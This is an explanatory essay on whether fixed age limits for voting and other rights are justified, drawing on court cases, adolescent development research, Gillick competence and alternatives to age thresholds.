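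It would be reasonable to let a 16-year-old vote before she could marry. The Conversation's *Why aren't children allowed to vote?* discusses the objection that voting is a serious business, so the right to vote should not come before other rights. But a decision can be serious for the country or for the person making it. Elections matter a great deal, though a single vote very rarely decides one. A 16-year-old's decision to marry matters much less to the country but could change her whole life.

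Even so, the ages for different rights have to be consistent. A young person trusted with one right should normally have any other that requires no more ability, though a state could reasonably set a higher age for an easier task if mistakes at it are more dangerous. But a state can't reasonably treat the same person as an adult or a child depending on which suits other people.

Oklahoma once did something close to this. Until 1972 its courts tried males as adults from the age of 16, but males did not reach the age of majority in civil matters until 21, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Craig v. Boren* (1976). So an 18-year-old man could be punished as an adult but lacked an adult's ordinary legal powers. Perhaps knowing that robbery is wrong takes less maturity than managing an inheritance, but that could hardly justify a gap of five years. Women became adults for both purposes at 18.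 Franklin-Hall gives another example of this kind of unfairness, drafting people into the army before they can vote.

### The people the line misclassifies

The first three charges leave room for an age limit, because children and adults do differ, a threshold has to fall somewhere, and a legislature can move a badly placed one. The fourth charge remains unanswered. A competent 17-year-old can still ask why she should lose a right because other people her age could not use it well. A better line would misclassify fewer people like her, but it would still misclassify someone as long as some people under it are competent.

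Defenders of age limits usually concede that the line is arbitrary. According to Cook, supporters of a minimum voting age tend to agree that it wrongs competent minors, but think this is justified because the alternatives are worse. They say that officials could abuse a test of competence, as they did in the American South to keep black citizens from voting. A test would also humiliate the people who failed it, whereas everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age. And age is easier to check and to defend in public than a disputed idea of maturity.

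Gosseries, in *Are early-age limits morally worse than late-age ones?*, adds some practical reasons for age limits. They make most sense when the state has to deal with a very large number of people, as in a national election. They can also protect privacy, since few teenagers would want an official to assess their sexual maturity, and they leave less room for human error than individual assessments.

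These reasons give the line a basis, but it still wrongs the competent people it excludes. If the state excludes them because testing them would be too difficult or too dangerous, it owes them a line no higher than that reason requires, and it should be willing to move the line when the evidence changes. The reasons also don't justify parents in being strict with a sensible teenager. As Franklin-Hall points out, parents can usually see what their own child is capable of, so they don't need age as a proxy.

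### Why not use race or sex as a proxy?

Franklin-Hall argues that liberals would not normally let a state restrict basic liberties by race, sex or class just because one of these was weakly correlated with some ability. If age is also weakly correlated with competence among older adolescents, he says, convenience cannot be enough to justify restricting their liberties by age.

*Craig v. Boren* shows that a real correlation can be too weak to justify a legal distinction. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state said this would make the roads safer, citing figures that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving, against 0.18% of women that age. The men were about 11 times as likely to have been arrested, but 98% of them had not been. The U.S. Supreme Court called maleness an "unduly tenuous" fit as a proxy for drinking and driving, and struck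 down the different age limits for men and women.

The same court is much less strict about age. In *Kimel v Florida* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether older state employees could sue for age discrimination under a federal law. It held that the Constitution lets a state use age as a proxy for other qualities without "razorlike precision", and that errors about particular people are irrelevant. It gave three reasons for treating age differently from race and sex: age is more often relevant to a state's legitimate aims, older people have not had the same history of deliberate mistreatment, and everyone who lives a normal lifespan grows old.

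These reasons apply only partly to the young. Everyone over 18 has certainly been under 18. But the legal standard is very easy to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated it with its earlier decision upholding a Missouri rule that made judges retire at 70, even though it had conceded that most judges probably do not decline significantly by that age. Such a rule can be constitutional and still be unfair to the people it covers.

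The federal law in *Kimel*, which protects workers over 40, sets a more demanding standard. An employer who wants to use an age limit must normally have strong reason to believe that all or nearly all workers above that age cannot do the job, or show that testing them individually is highly impractical. In the invented example, only 300 of the 1,000 17-year-olds are not competent, so if their rights had the same protection, a line at 18 could be justified only if individual testing was highly impractical. American law therefore gives a 60-year-old who wants to keep a job a stronger claim to individual treatment than a 17-year-old who wants to vote.

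The usual reply is that everybody passes through every age. A law that stopped women from voting would leave them worse off than men for their whole lives, but a law that stops 17-year-olds from voting applies to everyone in turn, so people who live long enough end up with the same number of years as voters. According to *Longevity and Age-Group Justice* (2023), the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure similarly holds that we can object to an inequality at one moment when it adds up to an inequality between whole lives. Crooked Timber argues that age limits on voting also show no contempt for the young, because they will gain the vote by growing up and can meanwhile join parties, campaign and support strikes.

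This is a good reason to think that an age limit is less insulting than a racial one would be, even if both were equally accurate. But it can't justify an age limit by itself. Gosseries points out that a restriction on freedom needs a positive reason, even if it creates no inequality between whole lives. A voting age of 40 would treat everyone the same over a full lifetime and would still be outrageous. He adds that age limits often create inequality between whole lives, because people who die before reaching the age never get the benefit.

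Some philosophers also doubt that equality over whole lives is all that matters. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, considers a society in which the young always flourish and the old are always miserable, though everyone does equally well over a lifetime. He says this seems unjust, but less so than racial or sex discrimination. Bidadanure herself thinks that age groups should stand as equals at every moment, so that none dominates or stigmatises another. *The Unequal Right to Age Equality*, which is about older workers, goes further and argues that we owe each person equal concern, including individual assessment, at any given time. On that view, a competent 17-year-old has a complaint even though she will be 18 next year.

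A proxy can also be accurate because of how society treats people. Gosseries imagines a society that keeps girls out of school, where sex would accurately predict many of the skills that schools teach. That would not make it fair to use sex as a test of those skills. He says the same may be true of age. If a country never let anyone under 18 handle money, its 17-year-olds would probably be bad with money, and the age limit would look well chosen. Gosseries thinks this may be less troubling when the cause is a practice like compulsory schooling, but a strong correlation is still not always good evidence for keeping the line.

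People also outgrow age limits, which makes it harder for them to challenge those limits in court. In *Craig v. Boren*, Craig turned 21 before the Supreme Court decided the case, so his own claim lapsed. The case went ahead only because a licensed beer seller, Whitener, had sued alongside him. A 17-year-old who challenged the voting age would probably be able to vote long before the judges ruled.

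Because everyone passes through every age, a short wait may be easier to accept, but it still needs a separate justification. A four-year-old's lack of competence is clearly enough to justify it, but whether a 17-year-old should have to wait depends on how much less competent people of that age are than adults.

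## How competent are adolescents compared with adults?

How adolescents compare with adults depends on the decision and the circumstances. When they have time to think and are not under pressure, they reason about as well as adults by around 16, and perhaps earlier on some tasks. Self-control in exciting or frightening situations, or in front of friends, usually matures later and is often still developing at 18. But these are averages, and adolescents of the same age differ so much that many 16-year-olds do better than many adults.

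### Decisions made calmly

In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about parents who commit their children to mental hospitals, the U.S. Supreme Court said that most children, even adolescents, cannot make sound judgements about many things, including whether they need medical treatment. The psychologists Weithorn and Campbell tested something close to this claim in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982). They gave four imaginary medical dilemmas to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21, interviewed them about their choices, and judged their answers by four legal standards of competence. The easier standards require only that a person state a preference or make a reasonable choice. The harder ones require the person to reason about the treatment and understand what it involves.

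Overall, the 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds were worse at understanding and reasoning, but the treatments they preferred were just as reasonable. So whether a nine-year-old is competent depends partly on whether the law requires a reasonable choice or sound thinking behind it. A good choice made for poor reasons may come from luck or from guessing what adults want to hear, so meeting the harder standards of understanding and reasoning is better evidence that someone can be left to decide alone.

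With only 24 people at each age, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between 14-year-olds and adults. The participants also did not have the illnesses in the dilemmas, and the authors noted that little research had tested real treatment decisions. Fourteen years later, Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) still described what psychologists knew about minors' capacities as "fragile".

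Medical Xpress (2015) reported research from Duke University in which people aged 10 to 16 often analysed economic choices more carefully than young adults did. Scott Huettel, one of the researchers, said that adolescents are not irrational but are less effective at using simple rules. Most adults refuse a lift from someone who has been drinking because they have a rule against it. A teenager may carefully weigh up how drunk the driver seems and how far away home is, and still get in the car. Good judgement therefore depends partly on experience as well as on careful reasoning.

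Much larger studies have measured executive function, the mental abilities people use to pursue a goal, such as holding information in mind, resisting an automatic response, switching between tasks and planning ahead. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35, with 23 measures from 17 tasks. In one kind of task, people must look away from a light that suddenly appears, although the natural response is to look at it.

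Scores improved quickly between 10 and 15, more slowly until 18, and levelled off between 18 and 20. Accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year between 10 and 15, but only about 0.02 a year between 18 and 20. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) On average, over 95% of the detectable improvement in accuracy between 8 and 35 came before 18, as did nearly all the improvement in speed. This counts against the popular idea that people cannot think like adults until they are 25. It also gives some support to an age limit of 18, but the largest changes came well before that.

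Later research has not overturned this picture. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function from Early To Late Adolescence*, published in December 2025, followed young people in China aged 10 to 18. From 11 until about 15, tests of inhibition, switching and updating memory measured three separate abilities. After that, inhibition and switching merged into one. This suggests that something changes in mid-adolescence outside the West too, though the finding is about how the abilities fit together, not how well 15-year-olds use them. A 2026 review, *Mapping the Relationship Between Core Executive Functions and Mind Wandering in Children*, accepts the trajectory that Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found. It also cites a comparison in which people aged 18 to 29 had better inhibition and working memory than people aged 10 to 17. That comparison is much less useful for setting an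 age threshold, because grouping 17-year-olds with ten-year-olds makes the older ones look less capable than they are.

### Decisions made under pressure

People rarely choose badly only because they cannot reason. A boy who would never plan to drive at 90 miles an hour may do it with three friends in the car. Psychologists sometimes call reasoning in calm conditions "cold" and decisions made under emotion or social pressure "hot". Psychosocial maturity is their term for the abilities that matter most in hot conditions, such as controlling impulses, resisting other people's influence and weighing future consequences.

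In *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009), the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues compared the two kinds of maturity in 935 Americans aged 10 to 30. Sixteen-year-olds did about as well as adults on tests of memory and verbal fluency, but people were still maturing into their twenties on measures of impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, resistance to peer pressure and concern for the future.

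Steinberg and others then looked for the same gap outside the United States. *Adolescents’ cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. The tests included a driving game in which players decide whether to risk running a light, a gambling task, choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and a questionnaire about resisting peers. On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16 and psychosocial maturity some time after 18. The researchers concluded that the law could reasonably set an earlier age for decisions that mostly need reasoning and a later one for decisions that depend heavily on self-control.

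One common explanation for the gap is that two brain systems develop on different timetables. Around puberty, people become more sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions of them, while their self-control improves gradually over many years. For a while, they feel strong impulses without an adult's ability to control them. The executive function results complicate this a little. If 18-year-olds can restrain themselves almost as well as adults in a quiet laboratory, the remaining difference probably has more to do with how strongly excitement and company affect them than with a general lack of self-control.

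The international average also hides large differences between countries. *Coming of Age* (Icenogle, 2018), a dissertation that analysed the same 5,227 people, found that the American results matched earlier research but that there were "numerous deviations" elsewhere. In some countries, such as Kenya and Jordan, at least one of the two kinds of maturity showed no clear pattern with age. In others, self-control reached adult levels at the same age as reasoning or even earlier. Icenogle thought that separate age limits were reasonable at least in the United States, but that the policy implications for other countries were unclear.

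Filling in a questionnaire about peer pressure or playing a driving game is very different from having friends dare you to do something dangerous, so these tests may understate how much adolescents and adults differ in real situations. But they may also overstate the difference, since adolescents who take risks in a game because nothing is at stake may be more careful on a real road.

Even if the gap is real, it is an awkward argument for setting the age of majority at 18, because many 19- and 20-year-olds have the same weakness and the law lets them make their own decisions.

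### Averages and individuals

Adolescents can do worse than adults on average even if many adolescents do better than many adults. Moshman concluded that age explains little of the variation in people's thinking after 12. In a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, he wrote that he knew of no form or level of knowledge that is routine among adults but rare among adolescents. In *Adolescent rationality* (2013), he argued that adolescents and adults both differ from children in kind, but from each other only in degree. He thought people underestimate adolescents partly because they overestimate adults.

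Scores at different ages can overlap a lot. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues' figure of 0.14 standard deviations a year puts the average 15-year-old about 0.7 standard deviations above the average ten-year-old. If scores at each age follow a bell curve with a spread of about one standard deviation, a randomly chosen ten-year-old would still outscore a randomly chosen 15-year-old on a typical measure about three times in ten. The average difference between 18 and 20 is so small that an 18-year-old would outscore a 20-year-old 49 times in 100.

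Some of that overlap comes from the tests, because even a capable person can do badly on a short task. Combining several measures makes age differences easier to detect. In *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, researchers followed 141 young people aged 11 to 18 and combined tests of inhibition, risky choices and the processing of emotions. The scores predicted a person's age to within about ten months, with a correlation of 0.71, so they accounted for about half of the variation in age.

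This is a fair objection to anyone who says that age hardly matters in adolescence. But the study included 11-year-olds, and these abilities change fastest in early adolescence. It did not compare 17-year-olds with 30-year-olds, the comparison that matters for the age of majority. Moshman's claim is therefore most convincing for older adolescents.

Mature adolescents can also be hard to recognise. In *Who gets caught at maturity gap?*, Galambos, Barker and Tilton-Weaver (2003) classed 430 Canadian pupils in the sixth and ninth grades (mostly about 11 and 14 years old) as 44% mature, 30% immature and 25% pseudomature. Pseudomature pupils, roughly, felt and acted older than they were without the judgement to match. In the maturity index study, boys further through puberty than others their age tended to have weaker self-control and take more risks. So a judge or parent who trusted the adolescents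 who seemed most grown-up could easily choose the wrong ones.

When researchers say that adolescents reach "adult levels" of an ability, they usually mean that the group has caught up with the average adult. But competence requires only enough ability for the decision in question, and most people probably reach that minimum before their scores level off.

### Abortion and the death penalty

American courts have heard this kind of evidence from both sides. In *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a Minnesota law requiring doctors to notify both parents before a minor had an abortion. The American Psychological Association told the Court that adolescents could make such decisions about as well as adults. The Court upheld the law only in a form that allowed a girl to go to a judge instead of notifying her parents. In 2022 the Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect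 a right to abortion at any age.

In *Roper v. Simmons*, the juvenile death penalty case, the same association stressed how immature adolescents are. The Court agreed that they are more reckless than adults, more easily influenced by their peers, and less settled in character. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, accused the association of having told the Court the opposite in the abortion case. *Adolescent rationality*, which reviews the Court's decisions on young people's intellectual and reproductive freedom and their criminal responsibility, finds the Court's view of adolescents ambivalent and confused too.

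Steinberg and colleagues wrote their 2009 article partly to answer the charge that psychologists were being inconsistent. A girl deciding whether to have an abortion usually has time to think and can get advice from a doctor, so her decision depends mainly on reasoning. Adolescents often commit crimes on impulse and with friends, so whether they offend depends more on self-control. If reasoning matures before self-control, psychologists could defend the girl's right to choose and still say that a young offender deserves less blame than an adult.

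This answer works for typical cases, but real decisions are often partly hot and partly cold, and it works less well for the case before the Court. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he planned a burglary and murder in advance. He told his friends that they could get away with it because they were minors, and he seems to have been the one putting pressure on others. An unwanted pregnancy, by contrast, can be frightening, and a girl may be under strong pressure from her boyfriend or her parents.

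The two positions are easier to reconcile because they answer different moral questions. The question in *Hodgson* was whether a girl could understand her choice well enough to make it, and in *Roper* it was whether any offender under 18 deserved the worst punishment the state can give. Someone can understand what he is doing and still deserve less blame than an older person, because he has had less time to form his character and less control over where and with whom he lives. The Court kept a fixed age partly to follow custom and partly because it feared that the brutality of a crime would make a jury forget the offender's youth. That is a good reason for a fixed age when the punishment is death, but it has no bearing on whether a 17-year-old should be able to sign a lease.

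### Does denying responsibility cause incapacity?

Holt thought that society makes children's weaknesses worse by treating children as incompetent. In the passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, Moshman attributes the difference between adolescents and adults more to "cultural expectations and restrictions" than to anything in their psychology. If they are right, 17-year-olds perform poorly partly because of the laws that their poor performance is supposed to justify.

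The best test would be to give some adolescents a responsibility, such as managing their own money, withhold it from others chosen at random, and compare how well both groups handled it a few years later. This would be difficult to do for most adult rights, though countries that have lowered the voting age offer something similar for voting. The rest of the evidence is indirect and mixed.

If legal restrictions were suppressing adolescents' general mental abilities, those abilities should improve when the restrictions end. In the American data that Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues combined, these abilities hardly improved after 18, when most Americans gain nearly all their adult rights. Physical maturity also seems to matter apart from age. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* used bone maturity to estimate physical development and found that, among adolescents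 of the same age, those with more mature bones had better working memory and processed information faster. *Chronological age and biological maturity are separately positively associated with inhibitory control*, from December 2025, also links both age and physical maturity to self-control and working memory in boys and girls.

These results make it unlikely that adolescents are immature only because of how adults treat them. But they don't rule out a social effect, because adults often give more responsibility to a child who looks older. The bone study also found that verbal ability followed age rather than physical maturity, which suggests that years of schooling and conversation make a difference.

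The variation between countries also gives liberationists only limited support. If maturity depends on responsibility, people should mature earlier in places where they take on adult work and duties earlier. Icenogle's findings are compatible with this explanation, but they don't show that responsibility causes the differences between countries. Flat scores across ages in Kenya or Jordan might mean that adolescents there mature early, or that tests which track age well in the United States work badly elsewhere.

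The claim is most plausible for skills that people learn by using them. Memory and reaction speed probably improve without the right to sign a contract, but knowing which contracts to avoid may not, and the rules of thumb that Huettel credits to adults come partly from experience. This is another reason to let young people start with small freedoms. It also undermines a common defence of waiting, because if 17-year-olds sign bad contracts for lack of practice, making them wait until 18 without any will not help much.

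## What could replace the birthday?

A state could replace its age limits by testing people individually, giving them advisers, or letting them claim a right whenever they wanted it. Philosophers have defended all of these ideas, and some countries already use parts of them.

### Testing each person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four objections to a test of competence. The state would have to examine an enormous number of people. It would need a procedure that people agreed on. The test might be biased against some group. Because passing would be worth so much, examiners could be corrupt or use the test for their own ends. The encyclopedia calls these problems "large and insuperable".

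Samantha Godwin, a legal scholar who builds on Cohen's work, argued in *Children's Oppression, Rights and Liberation* (2011) against presuming that age classifications are rational. According to the encyclopedia, she answers the objections by arguing that the state should bear the burden of testing, because relying on age risks seriously wronging people by denying them their rights.

This is a good reply to the objection about scale. Many states already test nearly everyone who wants to drive, and they don't refuse licences to good drivers because of the expense. Courts also assess adults individually when someone doubts that they can manage their own affairs. Godwin's reply is weaker against the other objections. Money can pay for a second examiner and an appeal, but it can't make people agree on what a good voter knows, and the harm from a biased test falls on the people who fail it.

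How much a test would improve on a birthday depends on how often the test is wrong. In the invented example from the discussion of age limits, 700 of the 1,000 people aged 17 were competent, as were 740 of the 1,000 aged 18. Suppose the state tested all 2,000, and the test was wrong about 10% of the competent people and 10% of the rest. It would wrongly exclude 144 of the 1,440 competent people and wrongly admit 56 of the other 560.

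| | Competent people wrongly excluded | Incompetent people wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 17 | 0 | 560 |
| Line at 18 | 700 | 260 |
| Test for everyone | 144 | 56 |
| Line at 18, with a test for 17-year-olds | 70 | 290 |

The test makes far fewer errors of both kinds than the line at 18, but so would almost any test, because the two year groups in the example hardly differ. Tossing a coin for each person would wrongly exclude 720 and wrongly admit 280, nearly as good as the line. Age would do much better if the example included seven-year-olds.

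A test for everyone would also take rights away from 18-year-olds who now have them, which few governments would dare to do. The last row shows a milder reform, in which everyone still gains the right at 18 but 17-year-olds can earn it early. Compared with the line at 18, this reform spares 630 competent people a year's wait and lets in 30 more who are not competent. The line at 18 is better only if wrongly admitting someone is more than 21 times as bad as wrongly excluding someone.

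These totals don't show which groups the errors affect. Suppose a fifth of the 1,440 competent people speak a dialect that the examiners tend to misunderstand, and that this group accounts for 108 of the 144 wrongful exclusions. Then 37.5% of the group would fail, against about 3% of the other competent people. The test would still be right nine times in ten, but it would discriminate against speakers of the dialect in a way that a birthday does not.

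Allowing retakes reduces wrongful exclusions but increases wrongful admissions. If everyone who failed could retake the test once, and the second result did not depend on the first, wrongful exclusions would fall to about 14 and wrongful admissions would rise to about 106.

Testing for everything that matters is also hard. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, distinguishes the capacity to make a good decision from the capacity to carry it out. She imagines three townspeople who will develop diabetes if they keep eating so much sugar. A refuses to believe that diet has anything to do with it. B and C both accept the evidence and want to stop, but only C manages to. An interview would reveal A's mistake, but B and C would give the same answers. Adolescents' reasoning tends to mature before their self-control under pressure, so an exam taken in calm conditions would miss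 the weakness they are most likely to have.

Even an accurate test would be less convenient than a birthday. *Age Discrimination and the Personhood of Children and Youth*, an essay on how the law treats the young, acknowledges that a fixed rule such as a minimum age is clearer in advance than a flexible standard, though it can cover too many people or too few. A landlord who signs a lease with a 17-year-old needs to know that day whether it is binding, rather than find out from a judge a year later. A certificate would solve this for a general right to make contracts, but nobody could issue a separate certificate for every decision.

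### Borrowed capacities

Cohen's plan needs no test because it does not require children to have the abilities in question. A child would "borrow" them from an agent, who would advise the child and try to make sure the child used the right properly. For example, a 15-year-old who wanted to rent a room would see an agent, who would explain the deposit, the notice period and what happens to tenants who stop paying.

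The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the child must follow the advice, the agent is making the decision, which is ordinary paternalism, and if the child may ignore it, they can still do whatever they wanted with the same lack of judgement as before. It also argues that a child who can tell good advice from bad could give themselves the same advice and doesn't need an agent.

That last step is wrong. Most people can follow a doctor's explanation and see that it makes sense, though they couldn't have made the diagnosis. Adults can ignore their lawyers, but the advice often changes what they do. In Britain, an employee must take independent advice before signing away the right to claim for unfair dismissal in a settlement agreement, but need not follow it. Advice helps people who can judge reasons but lack information or experience, including many 15-year-olds. It doesn't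 help a four-year-old, who can't judge the reasons.

*How Should Children Be Heard?* (2003) distinguishes authoritative views, which settle what a person contributes to a decision, from consultative ones. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention, a child's view is consultative and an adult decides. Cohen's plan would instead have the adult advise and the child decide. This makes the plan a real alternative to present law for adolescents, though it would not give young children judgement they lack.

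Other problems are more practical. If a child couldn't sign a lease without an agent, the agent could block it by refusing to help. Parents would be the obvious agents, but they may be the people the child wants to get away from. The state could appoint someone else, but that person might be the kind of uninvited professional helper Holt distrusted. Agents would also need clear duties, and *Howard Cohen, Equal Rights for Children*, the 1981 review, argues that Cohen does not explain where those duties come from. Cohen bases them on the idea that some rights oblige other people to act, but the reviewer replies that English and American law recognise very few such rights outside the family.

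A government could solve that by hiring agents and setting out their duties in a statute. But the youngest children would pose the same difficulty as they do for Farson's right to self-determination, because an agent would have no earlier opinions of theirs to follow.

### Claiming a right when you want it

Holt wanted rights to be open to anyone who chose to use them, which would remove the need for examiners and agents. Having to claim a right would also screen out some children, because a child with no idea what voting is would rarely ask to vote.

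Cook described how this could work in elections. A would-be voter of any age would go to a registration office in person. In a private session, they would give their name, address and date of birth, read a simple statement of the ballot rules and sign it. They would later vote alone in a booth. Anyone who managed this without help would have shown basic literacy and some independence. Given the history of literacy tests in the American South, Cook says the requirement is acceptable only where everyone has had a fair chance to learn to read. But a reform meant to let more people vote would still take the vote from adults who cannot read, some of whom follow politics closely by radio and television.

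Cook also thinks adults owe children the chance to practise. He argues that school councils and youth parliaments are poor substitutes because nothing of national importance depends on them. In a real election, a child who votes differently from the majority has a reason to think again. This is a strong argument for letting children vote, since one child's mistake does little harm, but it would not work for loans, where a teenager who learns from a mistake still owes the money.

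Opting in also works badly when somebody else wants the child to opt in. A parent who needs a worker, or a salesman who needs a signature, can encourage a 12-year-old to claim a right they had no interest in. A secret ballot gives some protection against this pressure because nobody can check how the child voted, but a contract gives none, since the salesman gets what he wanted as soon as the child signs. Also, the adolescents most eager to be treated as adults are not always the most mature.

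### Gillick competence

English law has tested children individually, for one kind of decision, since the 1980s. In 1980 the government advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. She lost, won on appeal, and finally lost in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

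One of the judges, Lord Fraser, thought it close to absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. People under 16 could already sue, give evidence on oath and make some contracts. He refused to hold that a girl could not consent to contraceptive treatment "merely on account of her age", provided she understood what it involved. Another judge, Lord Scarman, held that parents lose the right to decide about a child's treatment once the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". Doctors now call such a child Gillick competent.

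This goes a long way toward answering the objections to testing. Nobody has to examine every 15-year-old, because a doctor assesses only the patient who has come for treatment. According to the MDU's *Gillick competence*, guidance from an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, they assess each child individually and for the particular decision. They don't need a theory of general maturity. In a later case about a mother who was herself a child, the judge listed five things she had to be able to do before she could consent to her baby's adoption:

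- understand the decision and how it would be carried out
- understand what would follow from not going ahead
- remember the information for long enough to decide
- weigh it up and reach a decision
- communicate that decision

Bias is still a danger. A doctor who recommends a treatment may be quicker to see good judgement in a patient who agrees than in one who refuses.

English law gives less weight to a minor's refusal of medical treatment than to their consent. A 1969 law makes a 16-year-old's consent to treatment as valid as an adult's, but does not do the same for refusal. Capsticks' *Decision-making by 16-18 year olds* (2021), a law firm's commentary, describes the common understanding that a court can override anyone under 18 who refuses treatment. It discusses a teenage Jehovah's Witness who argued that her refusal of blood transfusions she needed should be final. The judge ruled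 against her.

The usual defence is that a refusal can be fatal. Godwin shows the problem with this through an example of two patients, aged 12 and 42, with identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. Both understand the odds and what life with a prosthetic foot would be like, and both would rather take the risk than lose the foot. The doctor thinks both are choosing badly, but accepts only the adult's decision. Yet the child made the same choice as the adult and understands it equally well, so treating them differently requires a reason other than their competence to make this decision.

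Later cases have settled who judges competence. In 2020 the High Court doubted that 14- and 15-year-olds could understand enough to consent to puberty blockers, drugs that delay puberty, to treat gender dysphoria. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *Bell v Tavistock* (2021) and said that clinicians should decide whether a patient was competent. But being able to consent to a treatment doesn't entitle a patient to receive it, and the NHS stopped routinely offering puberty blockers for gender dysphoria in 2024.

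Mills & Reeve's *Court of Appeal confirms Gillick competence is limited to medical consent* (2025) recounts a 2025 case about a 14-year-old boy whose parents had kept him in Ghana against his wishes. Everyone involved agreed that he was Gillick competent, and his lawyers argued that a court would therefore need clear and compelling reasons to overrule him. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Gillick is not a universal test* reports that the appeal judges rejected this argument, although they faulted the way the lower court had handled his case. They said Gillick competence has direct legal force only for medical treatment. In other cases, a mature child's wishes may count for a great deal but don't settle the matter. A 14-year-old in England may therefore be able to decide whether to have an operation without being able to decide which country to live in.

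### Emancipation

American states have long had a way for minors to gain most adult powers early. The 1981 review of Cohen's book cites laws in California and Illinois that let a court emancipate a minor. California requires the young person to be at least 14, live apart from their parents with the parents' consent or acquiescence, manage their own money, and have no income from crime. A judge can refuse if emancipation would be against the minor's interests. Emancipated minors can sign contracts, keep their earnings and consent to medical care, but they cannot vote until 18.

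Emancipation combines a claim with a test of how someone already lives, so it can distinguish Godwin's townspeople B and C. A 16-year-old who has paid rent for a year has shown more than an interview could. But the law mainly helps people who have already managed to leave home. A girl whose parents control her money and won't let her go can't build up the record she needs, and she is the kind of person Holt wanted to have a right to escape. An emancipated minor also usually loses the right to their parents' support.

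### Votes at 16

Most countries that have reconsidered the voting age have kept an age limit and moved it. The editorial of the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Children's and Young People's Rights* (2009) listed only five countries where some people under 18 could vote: Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Indonesia and Nicaragua. In *Adultism, Normative Power, and Voting Age Discrimination*, Wall (2025) counts about twenty that have lowered the age to 16, starting with Nicaragua in 1984. In Britain, the age for general elections will stay at 18 until the government's bill to lower it takes effect.

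Austria lowered its national voting age to 16 in 2007, which produced some of the best evidence on how people under 18 vote. Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger (2012) used survey data to compare them with older people. The under-18s were less likely to vote, but lower ability or motivation did not explain this. They chose parties that matched their own political views about as well as older voters did. This does not show that their views were wise, but it does show that they could vote for what they wanted, and adults are not asked to do more than that.

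Eva Zeglovits and Julian Aichholzer (2014) measured turnout in two local elections from official electoral lists, which are more reliable than asking people whether they voted. Turnout was higher among 16- and 17-year-olds than among 18- to 20-year-olds. One likely reason is that most 16-year-olds still live at home and go to school, where others remind them to vote, while many 19-year-olds have just moved. This is an argument for a voting age of 16 rather than 18 that doesn't depend on 16-year-olds being more competent than people assumed. Both studies come from one country, though, and a government could not safely assume the same turnout where schools paid less attention to elections.

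### Votes at any age

Wall thinks that lowering the voting age to 16 keeps the old mistake, because young people still have to be like adults before they can vote. He calls this attitude adultism, a bias as deep as sexism or racism that treats adulthood as the normal condition of a citizen. By some estimates, only about 6% of Americans could vote in 1776, though the Declaration of Independence said that all men are created equal. When women won the vote, still only 57% of the population could legally vote, and fewer could in practice because southern states barred black citizens. People had thought each excluded group was unfit by nature. Wall argues that the exclusion of children, who are about a third of humanity, will come to look like these earlier exclusions.

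He also reports that a group led by children in Germany challenged the voting age in court in the 1990s. The court dismissed one of the group's cases because children had no legal standing to sue.

Wall's history is a good reason to be suspicious when people with power say that others are unfit to share it, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong. Women were always as capable of voting as men, while a two-year-old isn't capable of voting at all. Wall would do better to emphasize that most democracies no longer require adults to show any competence. Canada, for example, does not take the vote away from adults with severe mental disabilities. If being affected by the law is enough to entitle them to vote, it should be enough for children too.

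Cook answers that being affected by a decision entitles people to have their interests counted, which is different from taking part in it. Parents can count their children's interests when they vote. He concedes that similar arrangements have often gone badly, as when husbands were supposed to represent their wives, but says that neglect and exploitation are abuses of the idea and not part of it. Parents could still neglect their children's interests, because some of them, such as well-funded schools and low debt, compete with their own.

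In his 2022 book *Give Children the Vote*, Wall proposed a way to combine the two. Everyone would have a vote from birth, and a parent or guardian would cast it until the child chose to claim it. This would make politicians care more about families, and no official would have to decide when a child was ready. But parents would have extra votes until their children claimed them, and nothing could ensure that they used those votes for the child. The child's right to claim the vote would be a safeguard only once the child knew about it and was willing to annoy a parent by using it.

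### A new age limit in Australia

While some countries lower the voting age to 16, Australia has added a restriction that ends at that age. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 in Australia from holding accounts. Courts can fine companies up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for failing to do so. Children and parents face no penalty, but parents can't exempt their children.

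Australian courts also accept Gillick competence, so a 15-year-old there may be allowed to consent to an operation but not to have an Instagram account. This would be hard to defend if the limit were only about understanding risks, but much of the pressure to use social media comes from everyone else of the same age using it. A sensible 14-year-old who stays off it may be left out, and a test that let in only sensible 14-year-olds would recreate the problem for the rest. A single age limit for everyone can remove that pressure, at least in principle, and none of the replacements for a birthday could.

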